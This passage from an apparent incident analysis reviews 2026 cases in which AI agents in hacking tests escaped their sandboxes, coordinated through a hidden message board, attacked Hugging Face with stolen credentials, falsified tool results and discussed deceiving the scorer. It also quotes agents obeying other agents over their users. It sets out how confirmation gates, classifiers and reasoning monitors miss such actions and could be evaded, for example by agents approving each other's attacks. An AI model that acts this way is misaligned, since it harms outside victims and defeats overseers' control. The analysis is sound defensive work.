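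On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI withdrew the shared package credential and blocked the known route to administrator rights. The repair stopped agents that tried to gain those rights on 9 July, and they succeeded again only after finding a different flaw.

Wijk and colleagues found that the messages resumed because sending them required only the minimal permissions for installing packages. An agent could create a directory in the rebuilt service without logging in, and other agents could read the directory's name. Creating directories by hand doesn't seem to be part of installing a package, so an ideal permission system would have blocked it. If the software could not allow package installation without also allowing directory creation, its narrowest permission was still too broad.

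Refusing new directories might not have been enough either. The service kept copies of the packages that agents fetched, so agents could see traces of each other's activity there before they had exchanged any messages. A shared store that changes with use reveals something about its users, even if they can't write to it directly. To keep agents fully apart, OpenAI would have needed to give each agent its own copy of the service or use a shared store that no agent could change.

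The responders had treated the problem as a stolen privilege, which was only part of it. Even with the credential removed, the rebuilt service still accepted changes from anyone who could reach it, served many agents at once and had an internet connection. A better test of the repair would have been to leave a note from one container and look for it from another, as the agents had been doing.

Revoking credentials can leave a similar gap, as it did when another internal model found the signing keys that earlier agents had left behind. Anyone with a signing key can issue new tokens after the old ones are cancelled, so responders also have to replace the key.

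### What OpenAI and Anthropic rebuilt

OpenAI's emergency measures on 20 July went much further than the repair two weeks earlier. Responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The company required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a small virtual machine, and at first denied all of them outbound access. It also blocked their access to the package service and later removed the service from that environment.

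The longer-term design assumes that an agent may take over a machine or a whole cluster. High-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. These workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached service that some workflows need. Other research workloads can fetch live pages case by case. Gateways and independent firewalls enforce the rules. Further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary, as agents had done with the load balancers. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining supporting services.

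OpenAI's third change is to test the boundaries repeatedly. It argues that one check is not enough, because several seemingly unrelated changes over a few days can create a gap. It is building tools that use its own models to attack the research environments and look for broken controls. For now, its existing security teams run the first assessments, and continuous testing by agents is a goal. These plans date from August, and an agent got past the DNS filter in September, so the boundary evidently still had gaps.

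Anthropic had started a large security effort in April. It set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity and retired some shared services. It also cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing (always-active) access to systems containing model weights or customer data. But the company says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The default block on its own clusters did not protect a test environment at Irregular.

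After the incidents, Anthropic moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. It had already been using its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, and it extended this work by having unreleased models try to escape its virtual machine software. It also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

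### Flaws, broad tasks and the price of isolation

OpenAI's report describes at least four previously unknown flaws in the package service that agents exploited between June and July. After responders patched or blocked one, agents found another. Removing a service or its internet connection is more dependable than repairing it, because removal also protects against flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

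However, some tasks need broad access. AISI connected its agents to the internet because it wanted them to work as a human attacker would. GPT-5.6 Sol used that connection to register accounts with outside network providers and to make a server inside its test environment reachable from the internet through a public tunnelling service. Limiting access to a list of download sites would probably have blocked both, but it would have made the test somewhat less realistic. Anthropic accepts that some tests will need the internet, and says it will work with outside evaluators on whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

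Permissions are also too coarse to enforce some limits. An agent allowed to comment on a software project can file an honest bug report or post under a false identity. ExploitGym allowed agents to obtain the flag only through one specified vulnerability, but permission to attack a program can hardly be restricted to one of its flaws. In both cases the permitted and forbidden acts may use the same access, so narrowing it either stops the legitimate work or leaves the forbidden act possible.

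Isolation also takes staff time. Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy during its spring effort, and its product teams paused most new features. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI began with deliberately conservative controls on its long-running model, then adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Such adjustments are sensible when a control blocks ordinary work, but each one could also open a gap.

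Isolation can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to contain, because an agent without the files or tools for its task may look for them elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did in May. Anthropic therefore asks its testing partners to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it. For a sealed environment, this means checking that everything the solution requires is inside.

### Layers that fail together

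Defenders can respond to most of these limits by layering controls, since no single control has to be perfect if an agent must get through several. OpenAI now recommends overlapping, independent controls for each security objective. If two controls each fail in 1 per cent of runs and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 per cent of runs.

This is a large improvement, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. If each run has a one in 10,000 chance of escape, the probability of at least one escape in 10,000 independent runs is still about 63 per cent. If the agent that escapes can tell the others how, they may be able to escape too.

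The calculation also depends heavily on the two layers failing independently. If half of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together in at least 0.5 per cent of runs, about fifty times as often as independent layers would. The probability of an escape then reaches 63 per cent after 200 runs.

In July, OpenAI's containers, virtual machines and outbound controls all let the agent contact the package service, so they did not work as separate layers against an agent going through that service. Two firewalls from different manufacturers are no better than one if both have the same exception. Layers can also share an administrator, so that one stolen credential changes both, or run on software with the same flaw. At Irregular, two companies could have checked the isolation, but both believed it was in place. If each relied on the other to check, having two companies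 added little protection.

An operator can look for such dependencies by asking what a single stolen credential, compromised service or mistaken setting would open. The layers also need separate tests. If the sandbox's network rules stop an agent, it never reaches the cluster's firewall, so a hundred failed escapes may provide no evidence that the firewall works. Testers have to open the inner layer deliberately, inside another closed environment, and check whether the outer one still blocks the agent.

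## Confirmation before an action

Some jobs need permissions that also allow serious mistakes. A confirmation gate leaves those permissions in place but makes the harness hold certain actions until a person or a second system approves them. An operator can also write "ask first" in the prompt. This works only if the model retains the instruction and follows it, even though it looks like the same control.

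### Asking first and having to ask

Replit's agent admitted to Jason Lemkin that it had disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). Summer Yue told OpenClaw "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. These instructions describe a confirmation gate without creating one, so when the agents issued the deletions, the software carried them out without waiting for approval.

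Both were therefore cases of instructed restraint. Yue had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but this didn't help. The compaction she blames would not have removed a gate in the harness, because the gate's rule is in the software's settings and not in the text that gets summarised.

Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive afterwards announced a "planning-only" mode. This mode is a hard boundary if the software withholds the tools that make changes, but instructed restraint if it only tells the agent to plan. An operator can test which it is by having the agent attempt a harmless action that needs approval and checking whether it runs.

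### How a tool call waits for approval

Suppose the coding agent tries to delete a database table. The model writes the tool call, and the harness checks it against a set of rules before running anything. A rule can allow the call, forbid it or require approval. If the call needs approval, the harness holds it and shows the command to the reviewer. If the reviewer approves, the harness runs the command and passes the result to the model. If the reviewer refuses, the harness returns the refusal, and the model generates its next step.

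Some tools also let the user approve a whole class of commands for the rest of the session. This saves time, but later commands in that class run without anyone seeing them.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents usually look for another way after a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the reviewer model in Codex, the harness responds to a refusal by telling the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. This is again only an instruction, but Codex also enforces a limit by interrupting the agent after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar limit for the company's coding agent. In automatic mode, a person takes over after three consecutive refusals or 20 in a session, and the program ends if no person is available.

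The agent must also be unable to change the settings that require confirmation. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files in its project without review, so if a project file could turn off approvals, the agent could turn them off itself. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a project setting to bypass permissions does not take effect, and the session starts in manual mode instead.

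### What should trigger the gate

An agent that needed approval for every action would be useless, so the operator has to choose which actions require it. Irreversible actions are the clearest case, because a mistaken approval can't be corrected afterwards. Connections to new destinations also need a check, because data that has left can't be recalled and the system receiving it may belong to a stranger. Requests for more permissions need one too, because each permission granted widens what the agent can do without asking again. Codex sends requests for raised permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites to a reviewer. For its own staff, OpenAI requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

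A command's name reveals little about its effects. The same command can send code to a team's private repository or to a public one, so Anthropic's classifier now checks where the code will go. Python scripts can perform almost any action, so permission to run them is nearly unlimited. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 43 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set a rule that let such general-purpose programs run without a prompt, and another 5 per cent allowed every shell command.

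Claude Code's auto mode sets aside these broad rules and applies more than twenty specific block rules. Several cover actions that agents have taken. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials, much as the PocketOS agent did. A gate on such searches would stop an agent earlier than a gate on deletions.

### What people approve

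Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering post, and 97 per cent according to its August announcement. These rates alone don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. But when Claude presented a plan, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. People may find a plan easier to judge than a line of code, or may have more opinions about it.

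Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic also had a product to promote, auto mode, which caught 89 per cent of the same commands.

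Independent studies also point to fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer detailed comments. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. The agents may have improved, although the authors attribute the shift to the reviewers' experience rather than the passage of time. Reviewing finished code is also calmer than answering prompts in the middle of a job.

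A confirmation prompt can fail even when the user reads it carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the file contains.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to confirm every action individually approved 40.3 per cent of the overreach. In a second group, a model handled some actions automatically but referred all seven cases of overreach to the users, who approved 46.1 per cent of them. Most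 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many let it read private messages. The sessions were too short for fatigue to explain these results.

A third group could set rules in advance, but chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. The participants had nothing real at stake, and some may have wanted the extra help. But even when a gate correctly identifies overreach and refers it to a person, that person can still approve it.

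### A classifier in the reviewer's place

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier. The classifier first runs each action it receives through a fast filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier examines it again with more reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

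Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff. The filter alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4 per cent. But the second stage also raised the share of misses from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the full system missed 5.7 per cent.

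A miss rate of 17 per cent in 52 cases means about nine misses, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic found that the classifier usually detected the danger in these cases but treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR", meaning to tidy a proposed code change, does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

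*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent 128 tasks in which the user's aim was plain but the permitted targets or acceptable risk were deliberately left unclear. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have blocked. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. On the 160 actions the classifier did examine, it still missed 70.3 per cent of those it should have blocked and stopped 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones.

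These results are compatible with Anthropic's. The classifier does well on commands that are dangerous on their face, and much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant, as it often does with overreach. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and says the miss rate on synthetic attacks supplied by Apollo Research fell from 12 to 7 per cent. But according to *Shall We Approve?*, a study from October 2026, permitted file operations in the working directory still skip the classifier.

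Replacing the human reviewer was still sensible for most users. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Adding the testers' decisions would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Had the two reviews failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of auto mode's 116 misses instead of six. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier works better than constant prompts, but points to the 11 per cent that still gets through and asks for more independent confirmation. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

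### OpenAI's reviewer and the Hugging Face runs

OpenAI's auto-review also uses a model instead of a person to approve actions, but only those that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by agents inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer also refused 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases in which agents went too far.

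OpenAI's preliminary finding is that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run OpenAI tested, but OpenAI does not give the exact share or a false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters in a hacking test because the assigned work also looks dangerous. OpenAI's account is also unclear about whether the reviewer examined every action or only those that would have required raised permissions.

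The company tested its own product on recordings of runs that it already knew contained an attack, so the test could not show how agents would react to a refusal. In a live run, one early refusal might have ended the attack, since later steps depended on earlier ones. But the agents might also have kept trying, and because they shared what they found, a single action that the product missed could have given hundreds of other agents a credential.

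### What a miss rate adds up to

If a gate misses a share *m* of dangerous actions and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* dangerous actions passes is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. At a miss rate of 17 per cent, the chance that at least one of five dangerous actions passes is 61 per cent.

| Test | Missed | At least one of 5 passes | At least one of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 25% | 69% |
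| OpenAI, synthetic overreach | 9.7% | 40% | 87% |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | 11% | 44% | 90% |
| Anthropic, real overreach | 17% | 61% | 98% |
| Ji and colleagues, unclear permission | 81% | over 99% | over 99% |

Most sessions contain few or no dangerous actions, so these odds don't describe an ordinary day's work. Across a company, though, missed dangerous actions still add up. If all seven refusals in OpenAI's example were correct and the reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of real overreach, about 75 of every million actions would be dangerous ones that the reviewer missed.

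The assumption of independence is doubtful, because if the classifier takes "clean up" as permission to delete, it may approve every deletion in that session. In the extreme case, it either approves all 20 similar actions, with a probability of 17 per cent, or blocks them all. A harmful session is then less likely than the table suggests, but does much more damage when it happens.

After a refusal, an agent can try another version of the forbidden action. If the classifier misses 17 per cent of forbidden actions and the misses are independent, an agent that tries three versions has about a 43 per cent chance of getting one through. The limit on consecutive refusals is therefore an important part of the gate. The chance could be higher if the reasons given for each refusal help the agent find a version that the classifier accepts.

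### What passes around the gate or through it

A confirmation gate is most useful when the harm comes from one recognisable tool call that the agent's permissions allow. The deletions at Replit and in Yue's inbox were such cases, and a gate could have stopped them. A gate can also compensate for a misconfigured boundary by holding a command that the operator thought the agent couldn't run. It helps against an agent that is trying to defeat a boundary only if the attempt reaches the reviewer and looks dangerous.

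Many actions never reach a reviewer. A gate at the sandbox's edge would normally have let through the messages that OpenAI's agents left in the package service. The agents' credential-collecting script on Hugging Face's servers could run without another tool call for OpenAI's harness to hold for review. A gate can hold the command that installs such a script, but once the script is installed, only detection and removal will help.

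A reviewer can also examine an action and approve it because of a false belief. In Anthropic's July incidents, auto mode's classifier would have received the same false description of the environment as the agent, because it relies on the user's messages to decide what the user has authorised. Staff at Anthropic and Irregular also believed that description, and might well have approved an upload to what they thought was an imitation of PyPI. Codex's reviewer also receives the agent's visible messages, which could include a mistaken argument that the target is staged.

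A rule could hold the first connection to any address outside the listed targets for review. This would work whether or not anyone thought the address was real. If the environment is supposed to be sealed, the reviewer should refuse the connection and have someone check the network before the run continues.

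## Monitoring and the response to alerts

A confirmation gate can hold only the actions that reach it. Monitoring software records what agents do across many systems and raises an alert when something looks wrong, but it lets the action go ahead. Monitoring prevents harm only if a person or an automatic control stops the run in time. Otherwise, it only helps the operator find out what happened.

### What operators can watch

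Network traffic shows which systems an agent contacts and how much data it sends, but much less about what the agent does on a site it is allowed to use. AISI had given its agents internet access, so a connection to GitHub would not have looked suspicious even while an agent was submitting malicious code there.

Identity records show who logs in, creates accounts or gains permissions. OpenAI reports that on 26 June agents created two administrator accounts in the package service within 25 minutes of exploiting the flaw that gave them administrator rights. Installing packages never requires a new administrator account, so an alert whenever one is created should cause few false alarms. OpenAI mentions no such alert, and responders found the unauthorised access nine days later.

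The harness can record every tool call and its result, and some useful signals in that record are very simple. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its impossible task eight times. If a rule had alerted someone after the first failed attempt, the run might have ended before the model entered anyone's system.

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model usually reads the agent's written reasoning along with its tool calls and looks for signs of deception or attempts to get around a safeguard. The reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. Opus 4.7 wrote that the website it was attacking was real and had real users, which should have been enough to trigger an alert. Mythos 5 mostly wrote that its targets were simulated. A monitor that relied on this claim would have detected nothing wrong, so monitors also need information about which systems the agent is actually contacting.

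The agent must not be able to reach the monitor. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that agents used those credentials.

### How soon an alert has to come

After the first visible sign of trouble, the monitor has to raise an alert, somebody has to decide what to do about it, and the run has to stop. Each step takes time, and an alert can prevent a harmful action only if all three are finished before the agent takes that action.

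A coding agent can delete a production table within seconds of the first sign of trouble. The Hugging Face intrusion left much more time to respond. Agents first extracted confidential information from one of the platform's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and first ran a command on one at 16:07. If OpenAI had received an alert at 04:38 and stopped every run within an hour, the agents would have had some production credentials but no control of the servers.

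A response that takes an hour can be too slow. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

Stopping the runs can also take longer than expected. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. They then found another version of the model still running, and shut it down on 29 July. The company is developing tools to let responders halt tests by the type of agent, task or workload.

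### OpenAI's alerts from May to July

OpenAI's technical report gives this record of what the company noticed and how it responded:

| Date | What came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports none |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which respond | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
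| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related activity | Responders investigated and began stopping the runs |
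| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their investigations |

Axios reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Better detection helps only with the first failure, because it doesn't make staff act on alerts they have already seen.

The events of late May and 27 June were mainly failures to escalate. In June the security tool worked, and the on-call staff correctly connected its alert with the test. They also knew that agents were using the package service to post messages to each other and to reach other systems. OpenAI does not explain why they let the test continue. Port sweeps are normal in a hacking exercise, so the staff may have seen the alert as a by-product of the assigned work. But contact between agents that OpenAI meant to isolate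 from each other was not part of the exercise.

The staff's investigation on 27 June also seems to have stopped too early. Agents had gained administrator rights the previous evening, but OpenAI first mentions evidence of this in its account of 5 July. An alert may show only one symptom of a break-in, and explaining that symptom doesn't rule out others.

The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it did not prevent the intrusion. The leaders in charge still didn't know about the message board that on-call staff had found, or why it mattered. A pause gives an operator time to fix problems, but it achieves little if the people who decide on the restart don't have all the information.

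From 8 July the problem was mostly detection. The agents returned to the internet that day, and OpenAI reports no alert of its own between then and 19 July, by which time Hugging Face had already shut the agents out. On 17 July OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a possible victim, apparently without suspecting that OpenAI itself might be the source.

On 20 July, Hugging Face reported details that connected the two cases. It confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found, and said its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package service and the outside account where the agents had stored files. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found these traces. If Hugging Face already had them on 17 July, the two companies might have identified the source by comparing findings that day, before the agents took over OpenAI's server cluster.

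The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the stored secrets at 14:43 and escaped to the underlying machine at 15:59. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. The alert led to the discovery of the whole incident but did not prevent the most serious damage to OpenAI's own systems that day.

### How Anthropic and AISI found their incidents

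Anthropic had no alert to escalate. It started reviewing its transcripts on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face case two days earlier. It stopped all its hacking tests the day the review began and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the company's records for about three months. The first search missed the January run, which remained undisclosed until September.

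The speed of the review suggests that the problem had gone undetected mainly because nobody had looked. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped find the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026), Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring.

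Two of the three affected organisations had not detected the activity when Anthropic reached them, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published. In other cases, Hugging Face detected its intruders, and a GitHub user warned a project's maintainer about Mythos 5's code. An operator cannot rely on outsiders to notice, because a victim sees only its own part of an attack and may have weaker security than a laboratory.

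AISI found its case through its own monitoring, but three days after the first unapproved action. On the morning of 28 July, its security team received an alert about data leaving a test system through the Tor anonymity network. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code submission on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved.

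AISI responded much faster than OpenAI did on 19 July, but its problem was simpler because its agents had not taken over its infrastructure and the alert pointed to a particular test system. Detection was slow. The alert depended on the unusual route the traffic took, and no monitoring covered what the agents did to people on GitHub. AISI says its general security monitoring caught the activity after the fact, and that monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked it sooner. It is now introducing such monitoring and checking past tests for similar behaviour.

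### Would chain-of-thought monitoring have caught the intrusion?

Before July, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring focused on coding agents inside the company rather than research workloads such as ExploitGym. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to reinforcement learning and to tests of its most capable models, and aims to cover every workload that gives a model tools. It claims its current system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

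The claim's timing is plausible. Agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, a little over three days before they first extracted information from Hugging Face's servers. By OpenAI's timeline, they wrote the first message on the new board about two and a half days before that extraction. An alert on either event would have come more than early enough to fit the claim.

The agents' reasoning also contained a lot of evidence for a monitor to find. Wijk and colleagues quote reasoning in which agents celebrate finding the message board and discuss how to deceive the scorer. OpenAI likewise describes the models as highly explicit about their attempts at deception. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents that wanted to falsify their records of actions showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain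 of thought.

Having more agents also makes detection easier, because catching one is enough to start an investigation. In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted messages. If a monitor had only an independent 5 per cent chance of flagging each agent, it would have flagged at least one about 93 per cent of the time. The agents were mostly copies of one model in similar situations, so the true figure could be lower.

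Hindsight makes the claim look stronger than it is. OpenAI knew what had happened when it made the claim, and says hindsight had made it better at finding this kind of behaviour when reviewing old records. It does not say how much the deployed monitors benefited from the same knowledge. It also does not describe a test of the claim, such as running the monitors on the July transcripts with their everyday settings.

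It also gives no false-alarm rate. Agents in a hacking test constantly write about exploiting software because that is their task, so a monitor could easily flag harmless runs. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 20,000 harmless runs, staff would receive 200 false alerts and, at half an hour each, would need 100 hours to clear them. They might then treat the next alert much as the on-call staff treated the port sweep in June.

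Nobody outside the company has checked the claim, which was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' work. According to a critical LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, OpenAI's report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models, so readers can't judge how obvious the warning signs were. The quotations in the independent report help, but the investigators selected them after the attack, and OpenAI allowed the investigators only 30 verbatim excerpts.

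OpenAI says that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool calls, but that none affected the logs its monitors see. However, Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a different record from those transcripts, but OpenAI does not say whether they do.

Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the investigators' AI analysis often missed key details or was wrong, and concludes that chain-of-thought monitoring may not be a very effective defence. This conclusion goes somewhat too far, because a monitor only has to recognise that one agent is doing something it shouldn't, while the investigators had to reconstruct a complicated attack by hundreds of agents.

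One of the investigators' examples nevertheless shows that models can fail at this simpler task. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The model analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents on the message board had approved the change. If a monitor treats such approval as a sign that a change is safe, a group of agents could get an attack past it by approving the attack themselves.

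Monitoring at this scale is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits analyzing about 1,300 transcripts, or around $300 each, although much of this paid for repeated analyses that a routine monitor would not need. OpenAI says it is putting significantly more computing power into chain-of-thought monitoring to intervene sooner.

Monitoring models' written reasoning could become less reliable with future models, because it works only if they write down the reasoning that matters in a form a monitor can follow. Anthropic says monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance. There was no sign in its pre-release audits that its models were capable of misbehaviour as severe as that seen in its incidents.

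A monitor reading the agents' reasoning would probably have flagged something before 11 July, but that might not have prevented the intrusion. The staff who investigated the June alert already knew about a message board and let the test continue, so a page to the security team would have helped only if that team had responded differently.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI has changed how staff should respond to such an alert. It aims for its monitoring system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being detected. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. It is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the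 page.

Under this rule, doubt is a reason to stop. The staff on duty on 27 June could not have dismissed the port sweep as a false positive, because they had confirmed that it happened and found its source. The rule would therefore have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe enough to page someone. But someone could still make the same mistake when judging severity, by classing the activity as normal for a hacking test. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, which will include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

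The rule might also have helped on 19 July. If staff had received the alert within 30 minutes and paused the runs 30 minutes later, the agents would have stopped at about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before they read the stored secrets. But the alert concerned identity activity in the package service, and staff connected it with ExploitGym only later. Until staff know which runs are responsible, they have to stop everything that could be responsible, which is a much harder decision to make in half an hour.

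The deadline does not cover when a run may restart, but OpenAI plans to specify who can approve a restart after an incident. In July, agents got back onto the internet less than a day after the tests resumed. Whoever approves a restart should therefore first see evidence that the agents can no longer do what they did before.

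## How far a model's own restraint can be relied on

Isolation, confirmation gates and monitoring act on an agent from outside. When they fail or don't cover an action, only the agent's own decision can prevent that action. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents faced that decision in July 2026, and their written reasoning shows how most of them made it.

### What the agents knew when they joined the attack

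Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its assignment. Agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended, and one noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, so we don't know what share of the roughly 700 attackers recognised that the attack was unintended.

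Agents rarely stayed out of the attack, even when they recognised it as one. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when it began, over 90 per cent soon joined in. Only about 20 per cent were taking part before an agent confirmed that a specially built dataset could extract files from Hugging Face's servers, after which participation rose steeply. OpenAI's instructions to the agents did not change, but the attack had become much more likely to work.

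These 533 agents were not a typical sample, because using the board was itself unauthorised. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 or so that used the board were at most 6 per cent of them. The others may have respected their limits, but they may also have solved their tasks or run out of budget before they found the board. The 90 per cent figure is therefore little evidence of how readily the models took a first unauthorised step, but it suggests that agents that had taken one rarely refrained from the next.

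### Impossible tasks

One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

An agent that can't do its task as asked has to choose between failing and breaking a limit. The ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved dominated the message board. By OpenAI's figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of this gap exists because an agent stops running once it solves its task, so a stuck agent has longer to find the board.

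An agent can also respond to an impossible task by giving up. The early version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic tested tried to abort first, and broke into a stranger's machine only after the abort command failed. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. OpenAI now plans to train its models to be more honest about their uncertainty and potential failures. This might help if training also rewards an honest failure more than a success obtained by cheating.

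### Orders from other agents

The agents could follow rules, but the rules often came from other agents. On the message board, they used labels such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from acting. In one case, a file that a team had planted in the package service disappeared while the agent responsible for it was silent. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to upload it, because the team allowed only one agent to write there. The teammate announced a countdown, waited for a veto, and uploaded the copy when none came.

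Another agent obtained credentials for a cloud service. It noted that the board had no hold on using them outside Hugging Face, and apparently took this as permission to see what they gave access to, although the board had no authority over anyone's cloud account. By 13 July agents were worried about impersonation, and at least 19 published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had sent a message. A signature could not prove that the sender had any right to give orders.

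Some agents pressed others to comply. One agent agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its own task. It reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." When it later tried to delay, another agent urged it to keep its commitment. Of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators examined, 25 had joined the attack at least partly because another agent had assigned them to it.

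Messages also made the attack easier to join. An agent that arrived at midday on 11 July found working code, stolen credentials and other agents assigning tasks, so it could contribute without planning a break-in itself.

Nobody has measured how much the messages contributed compared with the impossible tasks, since that would require rerunning the same agents without the board. Serious overreach can occur without hundreds of cooperating agents. Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) reports that a single Mythos 5 run accounted for seven of the 19 unapproved actions in AISI's July test. OpenAI still counts messages between agents among the causes of the intrusion, and it plans to train models to withstand misleading messages from unverified channels.

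### The few that held back

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. It noticed malicious datasets in a Hugging Face account, suspected that another agent controlled the account, and decided to stay away.

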